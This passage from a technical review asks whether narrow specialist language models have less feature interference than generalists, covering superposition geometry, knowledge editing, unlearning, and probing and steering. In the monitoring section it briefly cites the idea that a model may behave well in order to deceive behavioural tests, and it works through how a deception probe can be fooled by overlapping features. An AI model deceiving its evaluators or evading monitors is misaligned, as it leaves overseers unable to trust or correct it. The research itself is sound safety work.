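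It is also an assumption that the developer controls d, because training determines which features a network stores. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses toy models in which the important features each get their own dimension and many unimportant ones get none. Shi and colleagues add that features of intermediate importance can share dimensions in such models. If a developer removes nine domains from the training data and keeps the width, the network may use the freed dimensions for details of the remaining domain it previously had no room for. It would then be a better specialist, but it might store no fewer features per dimension.

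### Features that occur together

The bound counts every pair of features equally. But two overlapping features can disturb each other's normal readings only when at least one of them is active, and the most important factor is which features are active on the same input. A generalist can benefit from this.

Suppose its 10,000 features belong to ten domains of 1,000 features each, and every input comes from a single domain. With 1,000 dimensions, the network can give each domain a complete set of perpendicular directions, rotated at random relative to the other nine sets. The total squared overlap is still at its minimum, 90,000, but all of it is between features from different domains. When the model works on code, its code features don't interfere with one another, just as in the full-width specialist.

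A feature from another domain does not have this protection. Reading it while ten code features are active picks up an average squared interference of 10/1,000, or 0.01. A probe for deception that runs while a model writes code might be subject to this interference. In this idealised case, removing the other nine domains would not reduce interference for the code features on ordinary code. It would help only on inputs that mix domains and when reading concepts from outside the input's domain.

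Some evidence suggests that features in a real model group by domain. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) ran 10,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, and recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active in each block of 256 tokens. Features that tended to be active together formed large groups, which the paper calls lobes. One lobe was disproportionately active on code and mathematics, another on scientific papers, and a third on short texts and dialogue.

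A coding specialist would therefore keep features that often occur together and drop those that rarely occur with them, which makes crowding more harmful. If ten features are active at random on each input, any particular pair of the generalist's 10,000 features occurs together on about one input in a million, compared with about 90 in a million for the specialist's 1,000 features. Storage schemes like the two-feature example fail when both features are active, so they work less well in a narrow domain. Frequent co-occurrence also strengthens the training pressure to separate the features, but training can separate them only if the network is wide enough.

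### Correlated features

Features in one domain sometimes sit close together instead of spreading out. *The Geometry of Concepts* describes features that occur together as geometrically related too. Prieto and colleagues suggest that overlap between correlated features, such as "December" and "Christmas", can help the network, so a network short of dimensions can benefit from placing them close together. In their word-compression experiment, words clustered clearly by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but came back when the researchers added weight decay, which penalises large weights.

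Prieto and colleagues show that if m underlying patterns account for all the variation in the features, a linear readout can recover every feature exactly, however many features there are. So when features are correlated, we should count the independent patterns in the data, which may be far fewer than d. A narrow domain plausibly has fewer of these patterns than the whole web. The calculation above leaves out this point in favour of specialists.

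However, this kind of recovery depends on features appearing alongside the ones they usually occur with. The word "Beatles" was too rare in the training text for the network to give it a nearly dedicated dimension, and it was almost unrecoverable on its own. In 81% of the held-out samples that contained it, the network reconstructed it better from the full context than from the word alone, because related words, such as the band members' surnames, contributed to the reading. A monitor that relied on such a reading could miss a concept in an unusual context, where detecting it is often most important. The overlap also still makes steering harder, since pushing activations towards "December" will raise the reading for "Christmas" even when that is unwanted.

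Widening a network eventually removes the overlap, but some groups of features need more width than others. As Prieto and colleagues widened their network, the features for the months of the year became nearly perpendicular while those for the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped.

### Better ways to read a feature

So far each reading has used the feature's own direction, which is the simplest method but often a poor one. According to Shi and colleagues, when features are independent and vary equally, even the best linear readout recovers at most m/d of their variance, averaged over the features. This limit is one half for two features in one dimension, as in the earlier example, and 10% for both the generalist and the 100-dimensional specialist, so by this measure the two are equally crowded.

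R² is a harsh measure for rare features, though, as the two-feature example showed, and a readout can do better if it exploits the fact that only a few features are active at a time. Shi and colleagues compare two guarantees for inputs with at most k active features:

- A single linear map can read every feature to a fixed accuracy if the width is around k² log d.
- A decoder that searches for the few active features that best explain the activations can recover them exactly with a width of around k log(d/k).

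Both results require suitable directions, and both formulas leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate how wide a particular model should be. They do show that the required width depends much less on the number of stored features than on the number of active ones. With k = 10, going from 10,000 stored features to 1,000 reduces k² log d by a quarter and k log(d/k) by a third. A developer who removed nine-tenths of the concepts could therefore justify a somewhat narrower network, but not one close to a tenth as wide.

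The search decoder is also more complex than an ordinary probe, and a network's own layers may not compute anything like it. No decoder helps when active features cancel each other out completely, as the three features in a plane can.

### Sharing by accident

A wide enough specialist can represent its concepts without overlap, but training may not produce that arrangement. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that neurons can become polysemantic even when the network has plenty of them.

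Random starting weights leave each feature slightly better aligned with one neuron than with the rest. If something in training, such as a penalty on activations, favours using few neurons, this difference grows until a single neuron represents the feature. Two unrelated features may start out best aligned with the same neuron. If they align with it in opposite directions, that neuron can continue to represent both, with opposite signs, as in the two-feature example.

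We can estimate how often this happens. Two features have the same leading neuron with probability 1/m, and there are about d²/2 pairs of features. Half of the pairs that share a leading neuron have opposite signs, so we expect about d²/(4m) such pairs. For the full-width specialist, with 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, that is 250 pairs. Reducing the expected number to one would take 250,000 neurons.

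This estimate assumes that the features never occur together, so sharing does the network no harm. In a narrow domain they often will occur together, which should separate many of the pairs, so 250 is probably too high. But the pairs that remain have the largest possible overlap, −1. An ordinary reading of either feature works well, but steering towards one suppresses the other. This is real interference in a model that had room to avoid it, unlike the rotated layer, where every neuron was polysemantic but no directions overlapped.

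### Loss and width in language models

The formula k/m suggests that width matters much more than the number of concepts, and Liu and colleagues found a similar result in trained networks. They used toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features, and adjusted weight decay to control the amount of superposition. When superposition was weak, the network dropped the rarer features, and its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) depended on how common the dropped features were. When superposition was strong, the network stored every feature, and the loss came mainly from overlaps. In that case, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies and rose roughly in proportion to the average number of active features, which corresponds to k.

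The 1/m rule breaks down if a few features are very common and the rest are very rare. When the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, the rule holds up to an α of about 1.5. Above that, the loss falls as 1/m^(2(α − 1)). Token frequencies in ordinary text have an α close to 1. A specialist's domain could have a different α, so it is unclear whether the rule would hold there.

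Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. In the final layer, the average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, as the geometry predicts. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47% of it, compared with 50% under an exact 1/m rule.

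This is a good match, but Shi and colleagues caution that it doesn't identify what causes the loss to fall throughout the network. The measured overlaps come only from the final layer, and the toy model has no transformer layers. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so a fit across existing models can't easily separate the effects of depth and width. In their later paper, Liu and Gore propose separate terms for width, depth and training time, with the width term proportional to 1/m. In their formula, limited width accounts for one third of the reducible loss when a developer divides the computing budget optimally. They acknowledge that the theory needs more verification, and that the Pythia models cover too small a range of sizes to give strong evidence about width.

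Liu and Gore also describe the more common view, in which the rate of improvement depends on how often different skills or features appear in the data. On that view, training a specialist on narrower data could change how quickly extra width helps, whereas on Liu and Gore's own account it could change the size of the width term but not its 1/m form.

### The case for wide generalists

If interference is close to k/m, a wide model can represent many more concepts with little added interference. Increasing the generalist in the table from 10,000 features to 100,000 raises its average squared interference only from 0.0090 to 0.0099. Halving the width to 500 while keeping the original 10,000 features would more than double the original 0.0090, to 0.019. To offset the lost width by removing features, a developer would have to remove about nine-tenths of them. On this account, widening a model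 is a better first step for reducing interference than limiting it to fewer concepts.

Liu and colleagues go further and suggest that developers should encourage superposition, because among models of the same width, those with more of it had lower loss. This argument is about performance, and storing more overlapping features can make a network harder to edit even as it improves the network's text prediction.

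Interference also varies between features, which the averages don't show. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can all overlap equally at the Welch bound. That limit is 500,500 directions for a width of 1,000 and 5,050 for a width of 100. In the toy models, roughly m²/2 of the more common features had small overlaps, and the rest overlapped more. A generalist's rarest concepts may therefore have much more interference than the k/m estimate, and a concept that is rare in the training data can still be important for safety.

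Widening a model also takes many more parameters. Liu and Gore calculate that the best ratio of width to depth stays constant as models grow, so the number of parameters rises with the cube of the width, and a model ten times as wide needs about a thousand times as many. If the parameter count is fixed, a developer can only add width by removing layers. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, studied this trade-off in 152 configurations of small language models, with between 0.3 and 50 million parameters. They point out that overlap in one layer doesn't directly describe what a deep network does, so they measured how strongly the whole network's output responds to changes in its input, and how far those responses overlap. At parameter counts of 10 million and above, configurations that scored higher on this measure also had higher loss, with correlations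 of at least 0.95. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlation was slightly negative. Since the measure combines the strength of the responses with their overlap, it can't show how much of the loss is due to interference.

A specialist's developer has some freedom to make the model wider. For the Chinchilla family of language models, Liu and Gore put the best width at about 64 times the number of layers, but any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. Raising the ratio from 64 to 180 with the same number of parameters makes a model about 1.4 times as wide, but the 100-dimensional specialist would have to be more than five times as wide to match the generalist's interference.

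## Whether less interference makes knowledge easier to edit

Knowledge editing is a good first test of the second premise, that less interference makes a system easier to control. The main editing methods come with a formula for how much each edit disturbs the other facts in the same layer.

### A layer as a memory

Each block of a language model contains a two-layer network called an MLP. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory. The first layer turns the subject of a sentence, such as "the Space Needle", into a vector called a key, k. Multiplying the key by W gives a second vector, the value v = Wk, which carries stored information about the subject, such as its location in Seattle.

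To find where to edit, the researchers ran the language model GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored internal states, one at a time, to the values they had without the noise. The most effective early restoration, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

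Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), has three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k\*, by running the model on the subject's name after 50 short random pieces of text and averaging the results.
2. Search for a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer, such as Paris. A penalty discourages values that change what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\*, while disturbing its output for other keys as little as possible.

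The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C is a matrix that summarises the keys the layer normally receives, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text.

ROME inserts one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. They used it to write 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The edited model gave a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% when ROME made the same edits one by one. On questions about similar but unedited subjects, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits.

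### How an edit reaches other facts

An invented example with two-dimensional keys shows where this damage comes from. Each value is a pair of scores, one for Seattle and one for Paris. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0) and Pike Place Market has the key (0.6, 0.8). The rows of W are (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), so both landmarks get the value (1, 0), which means Seattle.

An editor now wants the Space Needle to have the value (0, 1), a change of (−1, 1). The simplest weight edit ignores C, measures how far an incoming key points along (1, 0), and adds that proportion of the change. The market's key points 0.6 of the way along (1, 0), so its value becomes

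(1, 0) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0.4, 0.6).

The layer now puts the market in Paris too.

ROME can avoid this mistake. If the layer stores only these two keys, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the market's key, so the model still places the market in Seattle. But if the layer also stores a third landmark with the key (0.6, −0.8), C⁻¹k\* points along (1, 0) again, and both of the other landmarks receive 0.6 of the change. Overlap between two keys is therefore harmless if the layer has a spare dimension that lets the edit avoid the other key. When the keys outnumber the dimensions, an edit can't in general avoid all the others.

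The proportion of an edit that reaches another key k is

p = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

If p is 0, the edit does not change the other fact, and if p is 1, both facts change together. Suppose that C covers exactly the d keys that the layer stores, that each key has m dimensions, and that every key is equally distinct from the rest. A short original calculation then gives an average p² over the other keys of (d − m)/(m(d − 1)), which is also the minimum average squared overlap between d directions. In the invented comparison from the previous section, an edit would typically move each other fact by about 3% of the edit's size in the generalist and 9.5% in the 100-dimensional specialist, so the narrower network again does worse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also argues from superposition that an edit must disturb other features, by an amount proportional to one over the square root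 of the width.

### Overlap between stored facts in real models

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what happens when someone uses ROME's formula many times. If edit i changes its own value by δᵢ, and a proportion pᵢ of that change reaches some other fact, the other fact's value drifts by

p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + p₃δ₃ + …

Every edit adds to the drift of facts the model learned in training. An inserted fact drifts only with later edits, so among inserted facts, the oldest drift most. If every p were zero, there would be no drift and an editor could keep making edits indefinitely.

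Hu and colleagues describe the drift as growing in proportion to the number of edits, which is true if the changes all point the same way. Changes in random directions partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of edits. If each edit moves an unrelated fact by 3% of the edit's size, 1,000 random edits would move that fact by roughly the size of one edit, while 1,000 aligned edits would move it about thirty times as far. With random changes, an unrelated fact drifts by the size of one edit after about 1,100 edits in the invented generalist and about 110 in the 100-dimensional specialist. The specialist has a tenth of the facts, however, and may need only a tenth of the corrections.

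Real edits may be closer to the aligned case. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) found that in models that handle both images and text, early edits changed varied sets of weights, while later ones kept changing the same small set, mostly in the same direction. The editing process creates some of the overlap here, so starting with fewer concepts might not prevent it.

Hu and colleagues measured overlap in real models by calculating p for every pair of keys from 128 subjects. They checked every layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, and found nonzero overlap in all of them. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same for the other. It was also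 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1.

Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, but the names probably just end in the same token. The researchers take the key at the last token of the name, and GPT-J's first MLP receives only the current token, so any two names with the same last token must have identical keys there. This is an obstacle to editing that layer, but it doesn't show that the model has run out of capacity.

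Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, larger models had weaker overlap, with values of p more sharply concentrated around zero. Hu and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that describes the shape of a distribution. Kurtosis is an imperfect measure because multiplying every overlap by ten would leave it unchanged, but their plots also show the values getting closer to zero. The Llama-2 models had lower kurtosis than much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, so size wasn't the only influence.

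For future editing work, Hu and colleagues recommend "larger language models with sparser architectures", which is nearly the opposite of a small specialist. This fits the geometry of interference, because larger models in a family are usually wider and so have more dimensions in which to represent concepts.

They also conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails, but their evidence is weaker than that. Their main experiments measured overlap, not how many edits each model could take before failing. Keys can also overlap without superposition, because each key is a mixture of many features. For example, two poets' keys can overlap because both people are poets. Because nobody has a list of a real model's features, *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) studies overlap in an artificial task with known features.

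### Edits that try to avoid stored facts

If interference comes from overlapping keys, an editor could restrict each edit to directions that no stored key uses, as *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes. These directions make up the null space of the stored keys, and a weight change confined to it, however large, doesn't alter the output for any of those keys. In the example with two landmarks, the direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the market's key, so an edit along it can move the Space Needle without moving the market. With three landmarks, no direction is perpendicular to both keys that need protection.

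AlphaEdit estimates the stored keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and removes from each edit the directions those keys use most. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B. The new answer had the higher probability in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On similar subjects that nobody had edited, the correct answer had the higher probability in 67.9% of cases, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT. But the figure before editing was 89.5%, so AlphaEdit still did a good deal of damage, even though it is designed to leave stored facts unchanged.

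*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains part of the gap. In real models, the stored keys typically use every dimension to some extent, so there is no true null space. AlphaEdit treats directions that the keys use only slightly as unused, so each edit leaks a little into stored facts. Over 2,000 edits, the leakage kept growing, as one would expect in a crowded memory, and often exceeded MEMIT's.

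However, AlphaEdit may mainly protect against something other than crowding. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions exceed AlphaEdit's default threshold in the layer they examined, so its projection blocks almost nothing. Turning off the projection barely changed AlphaEdit's scores in most of the settings they tried. Most of the benefit came from a second component, a penalty on the size of the weight change. In the drift formula, this penalty affects δ but not the overlap p.

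Yang and colleagues also tried blocking more directions. This reduced side effects but made the edits less successful, because the blocked directions carried information needed for the edits. Their own method penalizes changes more heavily for weights that strongly affect the model's predictions. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it modestly raised the score on unedited subjects, from 73.3% to 75.7%, with edit success at 99.9%.

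### How many edits a model survives

The early methods got worse as edits accumulated. In the MEMIT experiments, ROME did well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time and found that the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously, although it forgot almost three times fewer earlier edits than with ROME.

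Liu, Liu and Li tested newer methods with up to 10,000 single edits. Their own method, BetaEdit, adds a penalty for leakage and also protects facts from earlier edits. The table shows the percentage of edited prompts for which the model's top choice was the new, false answer. All three methods compared took earlier edits into account.

| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
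| Qwen3-4B | MEMIT | 97.0 | 85.3 | 0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | BetaEdit | 98.0 | 90.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| | BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| | BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |

A model can retain its edits but lose accuracy on other facts. After 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama 3's accuracy on unedited facts fell from 21.8% to 10.2%. The test is harsh because the edits insert falsehoods and the questions that follow are about closely related subjects. On a second dataset of ordinary factual questions, BetaEdit still succeeded on 96.6% of edits, and accuracy on unrelated facts did not fall. A developer who mostly corrects errors can probably expect results closer to the second.

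The limits also depend on the implementation. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of AlphaEdit's original results at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, the new answer was the more probable one only about half the time in all four models they tested, no better than chance. At 10,000, GPT-J was back up to 97.8% and Llama 3 8B to 69.4%. If interference accumulated steadily, scores should not recover, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is genuine. Liu, Liu and Li had found no such dip in GPT-J with a stricter measure, though they edited one fact at a time instead of in batches of 100.

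Some of the damage affects safety. After about 5,000 edits in Suresh and Hariharan's experiments, Llama 3 8B became much worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound alarming. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

Other work spreads edits across the network's layers. *LOKI* (2026) chooses layers separately for each edit and uses directions that the weights don't use, so it doesn't need a sample of stored facts. *HiEdit* (2026) also chooses layers for each fact, and gives examples of early and recent edits that still work in Llama 3 8B after 20,000 edits.

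The most direct evidence that overlap matters is a limitation that Liu, Liu and Li report. Editing methods normally attach a new fact to the last token of the subject's name, which differs from fact to fact. Attaching it to the last token of the prompt instead, often a common word such as "is", gives many edits similar keys. With that change, Llama 3's success rate after 300 edits fell from 96.8% to 54.7%, and by 2,000 edits the model had collapsed. The model, dataset and general method stayed the same, but the last token of the prompt may also be a worse place to store a fact, so overlap may not explain the whole drop.

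### Failures that fewer concepts would not cure

An edit can leave every unrelated fact intact and still fail, because people expect related facts to change too. If a model learns that a company has a new chief executive, it should also answer correctly when asked which company that person runs. MEMIT does not do this, and Meng and colleagues note that an editor must process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately.

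*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests a reason why related facts don't change along with the edited one. It argues that ROME and MEMIT mainly redirect the model's attention so that it no longer retrieves the old fact, which remains in the network. Blocking a small set of weights brought the original answers back, and a set chosen using a few edits also reversed others. Other routes through the network can presumably still reach the old fact. The tracing experiments on GPT-2 XL are also consistent with facts depending on several places in the network, since restoring the best early state recovered less than half of the lost probability.

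None of this requires unrelated concepts to share dimensions. A narrow model of company law might have enough dimensions to keep unrelated concepts separate and still store each appointment in two directions, or use it in several later steps of reasoning.

Edits can also fail because the editing method doesn't suit the model's architecture. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, AlphaEdit had little success with Phi-3 and Gemma-2. They suspect that Gemma-2 is a problem because it rescales the MLP's output, while AlphaEdit assumes that a weight change has a proportional effect. A specialist with the same architecture would presumably have the same problem.

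Some overlap also helps editing. An edit to "the Space Needle is in" changes the answer to "which city has the Space Needle?" only if the two prompts have similar keys. Editing works best with high overlap between different ways of asking about one fact and low overlap between different facts. At best, removing concepts from a model helps only to reduce the overlap between different facts.

### Editing a narrow model

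A direct test would be to train a specialist and a generalist of the same width, make the same edits to both, and compare the side effects. None of the editing studies described here does this. Meng and colleagues ran a related experiment, using MEMIT to insert a mix of up to 700 facts of two kinds, such as facts about athletes and facts about companies. The results were close to the average of those for each kind alone. But the experiment varied only the range of the edits, not the range of the model's knowledge.

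The closest experiment with a narrow model is discouraging. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network only on facts about 2,048 artificial entities. The entities form three different rings, and each fact states which entity lies a given number of steps from another. Before editing, the network recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts it had seen. Correcting one of its errors with a single ROME edit lowered recall by about 22 percentage points on average, including on rings the edit was not supposed to affect.

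Inserting false facts could be worse, depending on how far the false answer was from the correct one. Changing an answer to the next entity on the ring lowered recall by about 2 points on the ring that the method was meant to protect. Moving it two places lowered recall by 67 points, and moving it four places lowered it by 75. The network's internal representation of the entities formed rings like those in the data, and edits that distorted these rings more also lowered recall more.

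This network is a strict specialist, yet ordinary editing methods could wreck it with one change. This doesn't refute the interference argument, because the experiment had no generalist for comparison and a small network may be very crowded. Nishi and colleagues suggest that superposition contributes to the damage. But the rings point to another problem for specialists. Facts within one domain often depend on each other, and a model that has learned their structure may be harder to edit one fact at a time than a model that stores many unrelated facts. Nishi and colleagues saw a milder version of the effect in Llama 3 8B when they used MEMIT to rearrange the months of the year. The further they moved the months, the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

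### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is harder than correcting one fact, because the developer has to remove a whole topic or skill and keep everything else. Overlap between features should make this even harder, since removing one direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it. One response is to separate the features first and then remove the unwanted ones.

Marks and colleagues (2025) tried this with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to identify people's professions from a language model's activations, using examples in which gender always predicted profession, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They then used a sparse autoencoder to get candidate features and a causal analysis to find the ones that affected the classifier's answer, which left 67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. A person read through these and switched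 off the ones unrelated to profession.

On balanced test data, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% in Pythia and from 18.2% to 50.0% in Gemma. Switching off the same number of features at random did not help. Retraining the classifier after the edit raised accuracy to 89.0% and 92.9%, nearly as high as training on balanced data from the start. So a developer can sometimes precisely remove a concept from a generalist without first reducing the number of concepts it stores. However, this was a single task with a known unwanted cue. On Gemma, a simpler classifier built from 20 hand-picked keywords also reached 86.7%, well above the 50.0% SHIFT achieved without retraining.

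Even when a feature locates a concept well enough, the method used to remove the concept can damage the output. Cassano and colleagues (2026) tested methods that erase concepts from image generators by pushing the corresponding autoencoder features strongly negative. Between 43% and 61% of the resulting images had visible defects, compared with 1% or 2% from the unmodified generators. Pushing the features this way often moved activations outside their range during training. When the researchers instead used the features only to find the affected patches of the image, and then replaced those patches, the defect rate for one method fell from 57% to 16.3%.

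These methods also change activations while the model runs but leave its weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can skip the intervention and recover the concept. To remove the concept for good, developers have to change the weights, either by pruning them or by training the model to keep the unwanted knowledge in a part they can delete.

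## Whether less interference makes a model easier to monitor and steer

Monitoring and steering work with a model's activations while it runs, whereas knowledge editing changes its weights. One reason to monitor activations is that outputs can be misleading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, argues that tests and training based on behaviour can fail when a model behaves well in order to deceive. If interference is the obstacle to reading activations reliably, that is a good reason to build models with less of it.

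### Reading along one direction and steering along another

Most of the readings so far have measured activations along a feature's own direction. A probe can learn a different direction, v, from labelled examples. Shi and colleagues split a linear reading of feature 1 into three parts:

v·h = (v·w₁)f₁ + [(v·w₂)f₂ + (v·w₃)f₃ + …] + v·ξ

The first term is the signal. The terms in brackets are cross-talk, which is interference in a readout. The last term comes from ξ, the part of the activations that the features don't account for.

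Suppose that in a layer with two dimensions, "deception" has the direction (1, 0) and strength f₁, and "fiction" has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and strength f₂. A probe along (1, 0) outputs f₁ + 0.8f₂. An honest short story, with deception at 0 and fiction at 1, scores 0.8, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 raises a false alarm. A probe trained on enough honest fiction can learn the direction (1, −4/3), which is perpendicular to the fiction direction, so it outputs exactly f₁.

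The corrected direction is 5/3 as long as the old one, so random variation in ξ disturbs the reading by two thirds more. The correction can also make the probe worse on features missing from its training examples. For example, if sarcasm has the direction (0.8, −0.6), it added 0.8 to the reading before the correction and adds 1.6 after it.

Steering has a different problem because its side effects depend on how the rest of the network reads the features, which we can't determine from the overlap alone. Adding 1 along (1, 0) is the same as raising deception by 1. A later layer that reads fiction along (0.8, 0.6) will then register 0.8 more fiction, while a layer that reads it along (0, 5/3) will register no change.

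Steering along the improved probe's direction would be a mistake. Scaled to length one, that direction is (0.6, −0.8), which equals 1.67 times the deception direction minus 1.33 times the fiction direction, so a step along it removes nearly as much fiction as it adds deception. A direction that works well for detecting a feature can therefore be a poor choice for changing it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a similar point in *Steering LLMs?* about sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to detect each unit and another to write it back into the activations. They steer with the second set.

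The size of the push also matters. In the invented comparison of a generalist with a 100-dimensional specialist, with a threshold of 0.5, a push along one feature can reach about 17 times the feature's normal value in the generalist before it creates false readings by itself, but only about 5 times in the specialist. Beyond that point, every inactive feature with a positive overlap is read as present. Real overlaps vary, so side effects would appear more gradually. Less interference should still leave more room to steer, as the second premise says.

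### Reading named concepts from generalists

Concepts named in advance are fairly easy to detect in generalist models, although the interference argument implies that models holding so many concepts should be hard to read. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts in two of Google's general language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods that needed training got 144 short examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test included some deliberately difficult passages that used a related word in a different sense.

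Linear probes and difference-in-means are very simple methods. A linear probe learns a direction that separates the two groups of examples. Difference-in-means subtracts the second group's average activations from the first group's and uses the result as the direction. The table gives averages over two layers in each model. AUROC is the probability that a method scores a passage with the concept above a passage without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well the answer includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

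| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder unit chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder unit chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
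| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

The sparse autoencoder did badly when Wu and colleagues relied on the machine-written descriptions of its units, which were often a poor guide to what the units detected. When they used the labelled examples to choose a unit instead, about nine-tenths of the gap between the autoencoder and the probe disappeared. The model and its activations were the same in both cases, so interference in the model can't explain most of that gap.

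These scores are good, but they are less impressive given that a word-counting classifier, which doesn't use the model's activations, reached 0.914. Part of that classifier's success comes from statistical quirks in machine-written text. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their concept list leans towards particular words and misses more abstract ideas, so a probe that detects mentions of baseball may not be able to detect deception.

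A monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 can also raise many false alarms. Suppose that the scores with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, that 1% of passages contain the concept, and that the monitor must catch 90% of those. Among 10,000 passages, it would catch 90 and raise about 1,800 false alarms. At the autoencoder's AUROC of 0.695, it would raise about 7,000. Both figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary text because the test passages were awkward. Cross-talk may well cause some of these errors, but so could wrong labels, too few examples or a concept with vague boundaries.

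In a larger comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help when probing is difficult. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and others on small sets of autoencoder units. They expected the autoencoder to help when there were few examples, when one answer was rare, when some labels were wrong, or when the test text differed from the training text. On average, probes trained on autoencoder units did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, in all four conditions. They beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

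An autoencoder unit that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English sentences, but 0.64 after researchers translated the sentences into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The unit's description, "mentions of living rooms", was broader than what it had learned to detect.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that even a perfect list of the model's true features might improve probes only mildly. If so, removing superposition would also do little to help detect named concepts, because ordinary probes already handle most of the overlap. That fits the deception example, where enough relevant training data could remove the cross-talk from fiction. Interference may still cause failures on unusual inputs, but it doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to detecting concepts that people can name and give examples of.

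### Steering in practice

Steering is less successful. In the table, prompting beats every method that changes activations directly, usually by a wide margin. Prompting here means putting an instruction written by another language model in front of the user's request. The linear probe is among the best detectors but also among the worst steering methods, as we would expect from the fiction example. Wu and colleagues did not test whether overlap was the reason.

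With all the steering methods, answers followed the user's instruction less well as the push got stronger. The cause could be cross-talk spreading to other features, or a large push could be moving activations outside the range that later layers were trained on, as with the image generators whose pictures developed defects. Increasing the push alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

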